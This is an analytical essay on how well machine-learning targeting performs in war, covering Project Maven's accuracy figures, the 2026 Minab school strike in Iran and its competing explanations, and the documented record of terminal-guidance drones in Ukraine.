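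Manson describes much worse results in the early trials. She writes that Maven's first deployment was in Somalia, also at the end of 2017, where special operations troops found the software useless and disconnected it. A contractor later persuaded them to try it again, and it sometimes helped, but Kraus reports that more than half of its detections were still wrong.

The two accounts may describe different trials, but both could be true of the same software. For example, if a video contains 100 people and vehicles, the software might correctly identify 80 of them and also put boxes around 100 bushes and shadows. Someone who measured the share of real objects identified would report 80%, while an analyst looking at all 180 boxes would find that 56% of them were wrong.

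Some of the early mistakes were as strange as the ones that worried Scharre. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, mentions that the software labelled clouds as flying school buses in Somalia and, a year later, trees as people in Afghanistan.

Developers can also raise a score by making the task easier. Manson told Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* that Microsoft found it too hard to distinguish between kinds of object in one early model, so it reduced the categories to two, people and vehicles. The military had wanted software that could tell men, women and children apart, but a two-category model would be scored as correct for labeling a child as a person, so its score would not measure that ability. Manson stresses that this early case does not represent current models.

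### Performance in new terrain

Maven's models do badly in places unlike those where they were trained, which is the clearest pattern in the figures. According to *Point, click, destroy*, models succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan but 30% in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Manson gave The Wire China a similar figure of "30 percent accuracy or lower".

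The same thing happened when the US began helping Ukraine in 2022. The models did not recognise objects in snow and could not distinguish intact tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off. Analysts therefore could not use them to tell which tanks Ukraine had already destroyed. Manson says that "detection scores" fell to between 10% and 30%. The developers gathered new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had the companies retrain their models. The scores then began to recover, though she gives no figure for the recovery.

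These numbers agree well with Bloomberg's figure of less than 30% in snow, but they are not independent confirmation, because Manson reported for Bloomberg, wrote the book and gave the interviews, and the reviews retell her findings. She based the book on hundreds of interviews, and many of her sources had worked on Maven. Kraus suggests that some may have given her a curated view. That concern applies more to the success stories than to the low scores, since people who built a system have little reason to make up embarrassing results for it. A former insider with a grudge or a rival product might still do so, and outsiders can't check the results without the test records.

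Some independent evidence supports the general pattern, though not the numbers. Shanahan described a mild case in 2017. For *Building the Tech Coalition*, a case study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Probasco (2024) interviewed soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps who had seen a model get worse as the weather changed and had worked with the developers to improve it. Other operators switched algorithms off when they noticed that accuracy had declined. These military reports add to the evidence from self-driving crashes that learned recognition deteriorates when conditions change, and in one respect they are more direct. Distribution shift was a plausible explanation for the lost tracking in the Cruise crash, but redactions prevented outsiders from confirming it. In Ukraine, scores reportedly fell in new conditions and rose again after the developers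 retrained the models on images from those conditions, as one would expect if the shift caused the fall.

*Point, click, destroy* reports that even after a long period of use in Ukraine, Maven still made ten false detections per square kilometre searched. At that rate, a search of 100 square kilometres containing 50 Russian vehicles would produce about 1,000 false detections. Even if the software also found all 50 vehicles, fewer than 5% of its flags would be correct. The real workload may have been lighter if operators saw only detections above some confidence threshold, but the review doesn't say whether they did. The 60% figure leaves out the rate of false detections, which matters most to the people who have to check the flags.

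Manson also reports cases in which Maven did better than people. During a raid in Somalia, the software detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human analysts had seen. Another time, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into the area of an imminent drone strike. When the team later ran the same video through Maven, it detected him in less than a second. These examples show that the software can catch things people miss, including civilians, but not how often it does. The team also chose the shepherd video after the analyst had been slow to spot him.

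The most recent evidence is mixed. In 2023 the US began a large effort to collect images of Chinese ships and train models on them, and officials have since shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. But Manson told The Wire China that accuracy at sea is still "not where anyone would want it to be". On boats with a single camera, a drop of spray on the lens can interrupt tracking.

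### The Air Force's 25%

Writers often cite an Air Force test alongside the Maven figures. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, published in December 2021, reported a talk by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official. He described an experimental target recognition program, which neither he nor the article identified as part of Maven. The program performed well on data from a sensor looking at a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. When it received data from another sensor, looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

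According to Simpson, the 90% figure was the program's confidence in its answers during the part of the test that it mostly got wrong. People sometimes describe it instead as the accuracy that the Air Force expected, or as the program's score before conditions changed. Recognition software usually attaches a confidence score to each answer. If those scores are reliable, about 90 of every 100 answers with 90% confidence are correct, but in this part of the test only about 25 were.

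High confidence in wrong answers is arguably worse than low accuracy alone. Operators can work with a program that is often wrong if its mistakes tend to have low confidence, because they can ignore the doubtful answers. They can't do that when wrong answers come with 90% confidence. Simpson called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, though the article calls this a subtle tweak, so the result doesn't show which change caused the problem. The article also doesn't give the number of images or the program's score in the easier part of the test. The account is one official's summary of one experiment, but it is believable because he was describing a failure in his own service and still wanted the Air Force to keep developing such software. Air Force Times later described the 25% as accuracy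 "in real conditions", although Simpson had described a test of an experimental program.

Defense One also pointed out that driverless-car researchers can usually fix this kind of weakness by collecting more data, since pictures of pedestrians and streetlights from every angle are easy to get, but that similar pictures of Russian or Chinese missile launchers are not. If that is right, learned recognition could take longer to fix in military use than on the road, and the record of driverless cars would be too optimistic a guide to military systems.

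### Speed is easier to measure

Many official claims about Maven concern how quickly people work with it. Probasco reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. "Performance" here means efficiency, so a cell that quickly approved wrong targets would rate just as well. General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project as commander of the corps, judged its progress by the efficiency of targeting. The study gives no figure for how many of the chosen targets were correct.

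Probasco studied how the military built the system and deliberately left out operational details, so the lack of an accuracy figure isn't a flaw in her study. But the comparison of 20 people with 2,000 can't substitute for that figure.

Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs Maven's image recognition, similarly said in 2025 that one unit's targeting work had gone from hours to minutes in an exercise (Breaking Defense, 2025). Army leaders hope that units will eventually make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" about targets in an hour. At that rate, if all 20 people in the corps's cell did nothing but decide, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

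It is uncertain how well people catch the software's mistakes at such a pace. The operators who switched off failing algorithms were plainly paying attention to the output. But Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with the software in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." That may be automation bias, or the software may have been right each time, and only a comparison with ground truth could show which.

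### What official tests have disclosed

The military does measure Maven's accuracy. Probasco notes that the programme hired a company called MORSE to test the software continuously as developers changed it. NGA has also set up a scheme to accredit recognition models, and MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the criteria include accuracy and reliability. The agency has accredited two models so far, one of them from Maven. Whitworth told reporters that the scheme evaluates how a programme develops and tests its models, according to Defense Daily's *NGA Launches Accreditation Pilot for AI Models*. Accreditation may be a good sign, but outsiders would still need published results to judge the models' accuracy.

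NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, a page on the agency's website, lists as one of Maven's achievements that it improved the accuracy of its models "to meet or exceed" human performance in detection, classification and tracking. If this is true for all objects and conditions, the gap between 84% and 60% has closed. It could well be true for some, given the improvements in computer vision and the amount of new data the agency has collected. But the page doesn't specify a test, an object or a number, and the claim is hard to reconcile with Manson's account of the problems at sea.

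*Sensing the Threat* (2026), from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, goes further and calls the technology mature. According to the paper, the remaining problem is that intelligence and defence organisations are slow to adopt it. It highlights two uses, detecting changes over wide areas and following objects over time. Software can be very useful for pointing an analyst to a change even if it can't determine whether the new object is a tank. SCSP may therefore be right about these uses even if recognition still fails in unfamiliar terrain.

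Outside auditors have not published an accuracy figure for Maven either. In February 2026 the inspectors general of the Pentagon and NGA completed a joint evaluation of how well NGA had integrated Maven. The report is classified, and DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) lists it as having no redacted version. The NGA Office of Inspector General's public summary credits the agency with significant progress but says it had no formal process for prioritising and standardising Maven's AI capabilities. The summary gives no accuracy figure. Congress's auditor, GAO, also discusses Maven in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), but according to the blog post *Maven and USAi*, it uses Maven as an example of how an experienced agency buys AI. No published accuracy figure covers the recognition models that US forces used against Iran in 2026.

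## What does the Minab school strike show about learned targeting?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike destroyed a primary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US forces were using the Maven Smart System to help choose targets in the campaign, so people soon asked whether the software had picked the school. Journalists, human rights groups, a United Nations mission and the Pentagon have investigated. The strike has received more scrutiny than any other that may have involved learned software, but most of what the public knows about its cause comes from anonymous officials.

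### The morning of the strike

The Associated Press (AP) reconstructed the strike from interviews, video and satellite images in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood in the same walled compound as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The building had once belonged to the base, but it was fenced off and turned into a school more than a decade before the war.

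The 28th was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and when the news reached Minab, the school's staff phoned parents to ask them to collect their children. State media announced at 10:15 that all schools were closing. The provincial governor said the strike came at around 10:45, according to an early report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Many children were still waiting for their parents. AP found that munitions had hit at least five buildings in the compound but could not establish how many struck the school.

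Airwars, a London-based group that tracks civilian harm, spent months identifying the victims from open sources. It named 157 people, including 123 children aged 13 or younger and 26 school staff, and estimates that 157 to 168 people died in total. Some reports credit the count of 157 to the UN mission, but Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) gives the mission's own figures as more than 150 dead, about 120 of them children.

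The evidence that the missile was American is strong. It was a Tomahawk, a long-range cruise missile, and *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) notes that only the United States fires Tomahawks in this war. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (CENTCOM), which is running the campaign, said in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. But President Trump told reporters in the summer that he didn't think the United States had done it, and that he had not read the Pentagon's report.

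A Tomahawk flies to a location that people have chosen. No official account suggests that this one went astray, and the hits on neighbouring buildings fit an attack on the whole compound. The mistake therefore probably happened before launch, when someone or something treated the school as part of the base.

### How the explanation changed

The first explanation for the strike was outdated targeting data. On 11 March, The New York Times reported that a military investigation had reached the preliminary conclusion that the United States was responsible. Human Rights Watch (2026) responded the next day to the reported finding about the data. Reuters had found that the school had its own website and was active on social media, so the correct information was available to anyone who looked.

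On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether it had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. Air Force Times reports that 46 Democratic senators had sent a similar request days earlier. The Pentagon referred questions about AI to CENTCOM, which declined to comment during the investigation.

Other early stories blamed Claude, the language model built into the Maven Smart System. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concluded that a chatbot had apparently not played a decisive role, and instead pointed to outdated data and the steps between proposing a target and attacking it. The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people more directly. Semafor explained that human reviewers who had outdated information and did not compare new satellite photos with older ones would have had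 little reason to doubt that the area was military.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a June Los Angeles Times report on how the data had become outdated. The US had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool was not connected to the official database from which the military develops targets. Staff reviewed the building several more times without correcting the database. In July a US official told AP that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before, but that the discovery had not reached the people who develop targets.

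Bloomberg's investigation in September brought AI back into the explanation. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review told Bloomberg that Maven had included the site among its recommended targets and that some staff had trusted its recommendations too much. The headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, mentions only AI as a cause, but the article lists four contributing factors from Bloomberg's account: flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. *Bloomberg* (2026), a summary in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti, likewise lists excessive trust in AI alongside old intelligence and late updates to imagery.

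The September account adds to the March and June accounts without contradicting them. A false database entry can put a building on a list of recommendations, and a reviewer who trusts the list can then miss the error. Semafor's sources could also be right that people were to blame, since people decided how much to rely on the software.

These accounts may not be fully independent. The Decoder reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the target database, gave its response to Bloomberg, so the Los Angeles Times may have been republishing a Bloomberg story. If so, the June and September accounts came from the same newsroom. AP's official may also have relied on the same internal review as Bloomberg's sources. Articles that agree because they all rely on one review are weaker evidence than several separate investigations.

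The review would settle much of this. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays a CNN report, says that an independent investigation began in March and that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. By July most of the work was complete and CENTCOM was reviewing the findings, according to AP. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right". Lawmakers demanded its release on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). It was still unreleased when Bloomberg's investigation appeared in September, and it appears not to have been published since. By contrast, after a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

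Shalev says the UN mission's investigators wrote to Washington three times and received no reply. In a report dated 14 September, they found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) adds that they believed US forces had acted recklessly. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than proof in a criminal trial. The finding concerns what the attackers should have known and checked, so it is compatible with any of the technical explanations.

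### Four possible failures

The phrase "AI error" could describe at least four different failures at Minab, and each would leave different traces in the military's records.

| Possible failure | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Stale database entry | The target database still listed the school as a naval facility, and staff or software relied on the entry |
| Misread image | Recognition software examined a picture of the school and labelled it as something military |
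| Missed contradiction | The software had access to evidence of a school but raised no alert |
| Overreliance | A reviewer could have checked the recommendation but accepted it because it came from Maven |

A stale database entry is by far the best-supported explanation. The accounts from March, June, July and September all mention old or uncorrected information, and the error is easy to understand because the building had once been part of the base. The database also had known problems. According to The Decoder, it dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Some target data that the US used in Syria in the mid-2010s was already 10 or 20 years old.

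Old satellite images only partly explain the strike. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. If AP is right that the building was converted more than a decade ago, it was already a school when the satellite photographed it. Semafor says that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but an analyst could only tell that they were new by comparing the image with an earlier one. That may be how the analyst in 2019 spotted the change. Newer pictures might have prompted another look, but the main problem was that the military kept the old label after the building's use had changed.

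People typed in the database's records, and nobody trained it on examples, so a stale entry is not a learned failure. The world had changed and the system had not, as in distribution shift, but fixing the entry required no retraining. One person with the right access could have done it in a few minutes.

No published account presents evidence that a learned system misread an image of the school. Maven's recognition models could plausibly mistake a school beside a barracks for another barracks, but software doesn't need to recognise a building that a database already lists with its location and a military purpose. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven recommended the site. That recommendation could have come from an image, the database or both. It more likely came from the database, because the database contained the error that led to the strike.

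The officials who complained about overreliance on AI did not mention image recognition, which is weak evidence that a model did not mislabel the school as a military building. They probably would have mentioned such an error if investigators had found one. But the details may be classified, or the review may not have examined the software's outputs one by one.

Whether the software missed a contradiction depends on what information it had. The analyst's note was in a tool with no link to the target database, and The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never had such a link. If Maven had no access to the note either, it had nothing to compare with the false entry. The school's website was public, but a program can use it only if it was designed to check it. Some targeting experts now propose automatically checking potential targets against public services such as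 Google Maps and having people review any mismatch. This suggests that no such check was routine in February.

This was still a serious gap in the design of the whole system. A learned component would be at fault only if it had received both the old entry and the evidence of a school, and its task had been to notice the conflict. Software that detects changes in satellite images might have noticed it, if it had pictures from before and after the conversion to compare. The accounts don't indicate whether anyone ran such software on the compound.

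### How strong is the evidence of overreliance?

The September reporting matters most for automation bias, which people had previously inferred from the speed of the campaign. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the system helped the US strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. That is one target every 86 seconds. But the strike rate doesn't show how much time anyone had to check the Minab compound, because CENTCOM had reviewed targets before the operations began. A planner could have spent an hour on the compound in January.

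Bloomberg's sources, who were in a position to know because they were involved in the official review, said some staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Their claim is the most specific public evidence so far that automation bias contributed to a deadly strike on a target recommended by a system with learned components. The evidence would be stronger if the public knew who these staff were, what they saw on their screens, and whether they handled this target.

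"Overreliance" could also mean two things. An individual reviewer may defer to a recommendation they could have checked, which is automation bias in the usual sense. Or an organisation may give software the work that analysts used to do, leaving nobody responsible for checking it. The statement about staff who trusted the recommendations too much fits the first meaning, while Erfan's summary, which says the military relied on an AI system for work that once took human analysts hours, fits the second. The remedies differ, because training reviewers to be more sceptical does little good if their organisation has removed the review step.

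Semafor's point about outdated information makes it harder to blame individual reviewers. A diligent officer who read in the compound's file that the building was a naval facility, and saw one overhead photo of a building beside a base, would probably have approved the target even if a colleague had proposed it by hand. Automation bias made the difference only if reviewers could have done a further check, such as requesting an older image, and skipped it because they trusted the system.

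The Decoder describes such a check, an optional process called target vetting, in which staff test the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip this step for strikes on the first day of a new campaign. It is unclear whether anyone requested vetting for the Minab compound. If the commander skipped it because Maven seemed reliable, that would be strong evidence of overreliance. If vetting took place and used the same false entry, reviewers may have trusted the database more than the software.

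The Patriot crews Hawley described also trusted their machine too readily, and its software followed written rules. Overreliance in the Minab strike would therefore be evidence about how people supervise targeting software, whether engineers wrote its rules or trained it on data. People could place the same trust in a polished map that showed an old database entry, with no machine learning involved.

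### Did AI make an old error worse?

A false record causes harm only when someone acts on it. One argument about Minab is that AI amplified an existing error by letting the military act on far more of its records in a day without a matching increase in checking. The Decoder contrasts fast AI with an ageing database, and cites a Wall Street Journal report that the mechanisms for human review of lethal decisions were underfunded.

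An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that 1% of a database's entries are stale, and that a vetting team can check 100 targets a day and catches 90% of the stale ones it sees. If the force strikes 100 targets a day, the team can check them all. On average one is stale, and the team misses one in ten of those, so the force strikes a wrong target about once every ten days. If software raises the pace to 1,000 targets a day and the team stays the same size, it can check only a tenth of them. About ten targets a day are then stale, the team catches 0.9 of them on average, and the force strikes about nine wrong targets a day. A tenfold increase in strikes has led to about a ninetyfold increase in wrong strikes.

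The software makes no mistakes in this example. If vetting had kept pace with the strikes, wrong strikes would have risen only tenfold, in line with the number of targets. Nearly all the harm beyond that comes from the decision not to expand the vetting team. The argument is convincing as a warning about pace, but not as a criticism of AI in particular, because any fast planning tool could cause the same harm.

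Researchers have no published figure to test the argument on the Iran campaign. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the campaign had struck 13,000 targets after one month. To show amplification, researchers would need to know what share of those targets were wrong because of stale data, and how that share compares with earlier wars. One terrible case among thousands can't provide a rate. Airwars found that the campaign hit more sites in its opening days than other recent US or Israeli campaigns, including the one in Gaza, but more strikes would produce more errors even at the same error rate.

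The opposing argument is that blaming AI hides the fault of institutions. Sarah Yager of Human Rights Watch said the attack could not "be boiled down to a blameless mistake". Jack Shanahan, a former head of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said targeting had withered as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. Shanahan helped bring AI into the military, so he has some reason to direct criticism away from it. But his complaint about staffing also reflects badly on the institution he served, and the state of the database supports him.

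After taking office, Hegseth sharply cut the staff of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the Pentagon had created on Congress's orders in late 2022. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, told AP that the cuts ended its work updating the no-strike lists, which record protected places such as schools and hospitals. A former Pentagon official called the school bombing a natural result of such cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

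The staffing cuts can't have caused the original error, which was years old by then. Bryant said that people at the Pentagon knew the no-strike list was out of date while he worked there. The cuts plausibly contributed by removing a chance to correct the error in time, but nobody has shown that the office would have reached this school before the war.

The same kind of error can happen without AI. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the people who selected the target had mistaken the embassy for a Yugoslav military supply office. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that the military and intelligence databases used to check targets had the wrong location for the embassy, and that no step in the review caught the mistake. That campaign moved far more slowly than the one in Iran.

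The Belgrade case supports the institutional argument about what caused the error, but it doesn't refute the amplification argument, which is about how often such errors lead to strikes. Both arguments can be right about Minab. Human neglect left a false record in place, and a system built for speed may have made it more likely that someone would act on it before anyone corrected it. The evidence for neglect is much better, because it includes a specific note, a specific database and a named official's account of the no-strike list. The amplification argument still depends on a plausible mechanism and a brief description of what Bloomberg's sources said.

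Former officials told O'Connor in November that the AI systems used in the war had largely performed as programmed, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. They were describing the whole campaign, but their account fits what is public about Minab. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, added that forces mainly use these systems to generate as many potential targets as possible. If so, software working as intended would have passed on a false entry as readily as a true one.

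### What remains unknown about perception

The Minab strike is firm evidence that a military using a modern targeting platform can attack a school because of an old record, but it does not yet show that learned perception failed. Even a perfect recognition model might not have prevented the strike, because a model trained to find buildings, vehicles and missile launchers could correctly identify every object in the compound without determining that one building was a school.

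Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior US officials credited Maven with identifying top-priority targets and helping to choose weapons. That shows the software mattered to the campaign, but Maven is a platform with many parts. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven recommended the school, but knowing this doesn't identify which part went wrong, much as knowing that Uber's car hit the pedestrian in Tempe doesn't identify what went wrong in the car.

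In Tempe, investigators had the software's log, and Uber could replay the recorded data through a changed version of the program. If the Pentagon kept the necessary records from Minab, its engineers could run a similar test by correcting the database entry, leaving everything else as it was in February, and checking whether Maven still recommended the building. If the recommendation disappeared, the stale entry was the cause. If the recommendation remained, the engineers could look for an image or another data source that had produced it, and a learned failure would become a serious possibility.

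On the public evidence, the closest parallel among the driving cases is the mislabelled map in the Cruise crash. Both the map label and the Minab database entry were errors in stored data, and better object recognition would not have corrected either one.

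## How well documented is machine vision in Ukrainian attack drones?

Ukrainian officials, soldiers and manufacturers describe attack drones that use machine vision to steer themselves into a target, and some of them quote success rates of 70% or more. These drones are the closest military counterpart to a self-driving car, since an onboard computer uses camera images to steer a moving machine. But the published rates mostly measure how often a drone reached the object its pilot had picked, and they don't measure how often that object was the right one.

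### The last few hundred metres

The most common attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by watching live video from the drone's camera. Kateryna Bondar interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers for *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study from the think tank CSIS. The study explains why pilots so often miss. The signal can lag by two or three seconds, while a lorry at 50 km/h travels 28 to 42 metres. Hills and buildings block the radio link. Russian units also protect valuable equipment with portable jammers, which cut the link within 200 to 300 metres, during the drone's final approach.

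Terminal guidance lets the drone finish the attack without the pilot. Manufacturers told CSIS that a Ukrainian module called VGI-9 is one of the most widely used systems. The pilot enters a PIN and flies the drone towards the target area. If jamming disrupts the link on the way, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has passed through the jamming. The pilot then searches the video for a target, using an enlarged view in the corner of the screen, and locks on to one. The software then follows that object from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it, even if jamming cuts the link. While the link still works, the pilot can adjust the aim slightly, for example towards a tank's thinner armour.

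The software usually flies the last 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones*. If a jammer reaches 250 metres and the pilot locks on at 500, the drone already has its target when it enters the jammed zone. But the pilot has to choose the object from further away, when it is smaller on the screen, and many FPV drones still send low-resolution analogue video. After the link fails, the pilot cannot call the drone off, even on realising that the "tank" was a tractor.

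### Following an object and recognising one

Tracking and recognition are different tasks. A tracker follows whatever the pilot has pointed it at, whether that is a tank or a tractor. A recognition program, like Maven's, looks for types of object and can propose a target the pilot has not noticed. Journalists and manufacturers call both "AI targeting", but only recognition can misidentify an object.

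Some trackers may not use machine learning. Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues explain in *Mapping the MilTech War* (2026) that basic systems follow visual contrast and need no training, while more advanced ones use machine learning to classify objects and stay locked on a target in cluttered scenes. They write that VGI-9 relies mainly on deterministic algorithms in the final phase, although their source is the maker's website. If so, a miss by VGI-9, one of Ukraine's most widely used "AI" systems, might not be a learned targeting failure.

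The TFL-1, a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, has a learned part. In a demonstration for CSIS, the pilot found and chose a moving truck on the video, then flipped a switch, and a red square appeared around the truck. One algorithm tracked the truck and another flew the drone, while a neural network kept refining the truck's outline.

ZIR, another Ukrainian module, was trained on publicly available data to detect infantry, civilian cars, minivans, lorries, artillery and tanks, and can lock on to them from a kilometre away. The Saker Scout drone can reportedly identify up to 64 types of military target and send their coordinates to other weapons.

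| System | Who or what finds the object | What the learned part does |
|---|---|---|
| VGI-9 | Pilot | Possibly nothing in the final phase |
| TFL-1 | Pilot | Refines the outline of the tracked object |
| ZIR | Software | Detects objects and sorts them by type |
| Saker Scout | Software | Identifies types of military target |

In early 2025 people still made the decision to attack, according to CSIS, but later accounts describe weapons that may not need that decision. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* reports that some systems can already attack soldiers without human input, as their creators acknowledge. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes a Russian drone that reportedly detects, classifies and selects targets itself, with no operator to authorise the strike. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 of them a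 day in tests. BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* describes a similar Russian drone that the Ukrainian specialist Serhiy Beskrestnov examined after it was intercepted. Captured drones are good evidence of what equipment the other side has put on board, but poor evidence of how often that equipment picks the right target, because the examiner doesn't have the results of the drone's attacks.

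### Where the 70–80% figure comes from

The best-known performance claim is that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone attacks from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. It comes from a CSIS study, which cites no trial but says that several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed that the figures were correct. Their agreement is some evidence, since soldiers have little reason to praise equipment that doesn't work. But some of the interviewees sell these systems, and they could all have heard the figures from the same source.

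The numbers also look like rounded impressions. The same study reports that guidance makes strikes three to four times more likely to succeed. That fits a rise from 20% to 70% or 80%, but a rise from 10% would be seven- or eightfold. Front-line operators told Bondar that highly skilled pilots already hit 30–50% of the time without guidance. For those pilots, reaching 70–80% would be a 1.4- to 2.7-fold improvement.

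The study also states that units with guided drones often need only one or two per target instead of eight or nine. This could be the same estimate in another form rather than separate evidence. At a success rate of 12%, a unit needs about eight drones per hit on average, and at 75% it needs 1.3.

It is also unclear which drones the rate includes, because CSIS doesn't explain whether an engagement in its "target engagement success rate" starts at launch or at lock-on. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, loses 40 to jamming and accidents on the way, and gets 60 close enough to lock on. If 45 of them hit, the success rate is 45% counted from launch but 75% counted from lock-on. The difference could be large in practice, because many drones may be lost before they get close enough for terminal guidance to help. In 2024, the head of one Ukrainian drone manufacturer complained that Russian forces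 were jamming along the front line instead of near the target, which made it hard to stay connected to drones after launch.

"Success" is also loosely defined. Operators expect a guided drone to strike within what they call a reasonable radius, so it will probably hit the tank but not necessarily the part that would destroy it. A disabled tank may still be a good result for a cheap drone, but comparing guided and pilot-flown drones is fair only if equally imprecise hits counted as successes for both.

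### The maker's figures for TFL-1

The Fourth Law's chief executive, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told UNITED24 Media reporter Litnarovych in September 2025 that the company's system had made strikes two to four times more effective. A drone with the company's module was entering mass production at the time. Defence Connect's *The Fourth Law announces successful results*, an article about new investment in the company, gives the company's range as two to five times. A multiple like this could mean very different hit rates, since doubling 10% gives 20%, while quadrupling 20% gives 80%.

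The company profits from high figures, but its customers' behaviour suggests that the module is at least useful. DroneXL (2026) reports that pilots have flown with it since March 2025 and that dozens of Ukrainian units now use it, which they probably wouldn't keep doing if it didn't help. However, Azhnyuk has said that the module adds only about 10% to a drone's cost, so it would be worth buying even if it raised the number of hits by only a fifth. Demand for it therefore doesn't confirm the claimed two- to fourfold increase.

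One small test has a stated number of launches. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reports that the first ten launches with the TFL-1 module all hit their designated targets. A soldier involved said the module could track a moving target from 400 metres. The result is encouraging, but a module with a true hit rate of 80% would still hit ten out of ten about one time in nine. A unit trying out a new module may also choose good weather and an easy target, which would raise the hit rate.

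Ukraine also rewards confirmed strikes with points that increase a unit's purchasing power, which DroneXL describes as part of a programme called eBall. This gives units a reason to document hits carefully, but also to count doubtful ones. A neutral reviewer would also need to see footage of the misses.

### The Lancet that hit a debris pile

The most specific public account of a guidance failure concerns a Russian drone, the Lancet-3. It is a loitering munition, which circles an area and then dives into a target. The Institute for the Study of War says that in combat footage from late January 2024, a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and struck a pile of debris. The institute also says that the Lancet's automatic lock had reportedly been glitching since late 2023.

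The simplest explanation is that the tracker lost the vehicle and started following the debris. Tracking also went wrong in the Cruise crash, but the Lancet video has no accompanying software log. A damaged control surface or a late command from the operator could also have turned the drone, and it is uncertain how much of the Lancet's guidance was learned. The video shows that a drone can lock on to one object and hit another, but it doesn't show what caused this in the Lancet's case.

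Other evidence makes a software problem more likely. Breaking Defense reported in 2025 that Russia had apparently dropped the feature from the Lancet after introducing it, which would make sense if the feature was unreliable. Russia may have dropped it only temporarily, since Kostiuk and colleagues wrote in 2026 that Russia was integrating automatic guidance into the Lancet and similar weapons.

Ukrainian developers have had trouble too. In May 2025 a manufacturer who had tested machine-vision drones for almost two years told the Institute for the Study of War's source that the technology was still "raw" and worked only moderately well on front-line drones. It normally worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones, but quadcopters had difficulty following moving targets, and their cameras couldn't recognise a target at 500 metres. This is strong testimony because it came from someone who makes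 such drones.

That figure conflicts with CSIS, which reports an average recognition distance in combat of 1 kilometre, and up to 2 kilometres in good conditions. The two studies appeared within three months of each other, so progress can't explain much of the gap. Better cameras probably explain more. The larger figure may describe the best modules on the market, and the smaller one the cheap FPV drones that most units fly.

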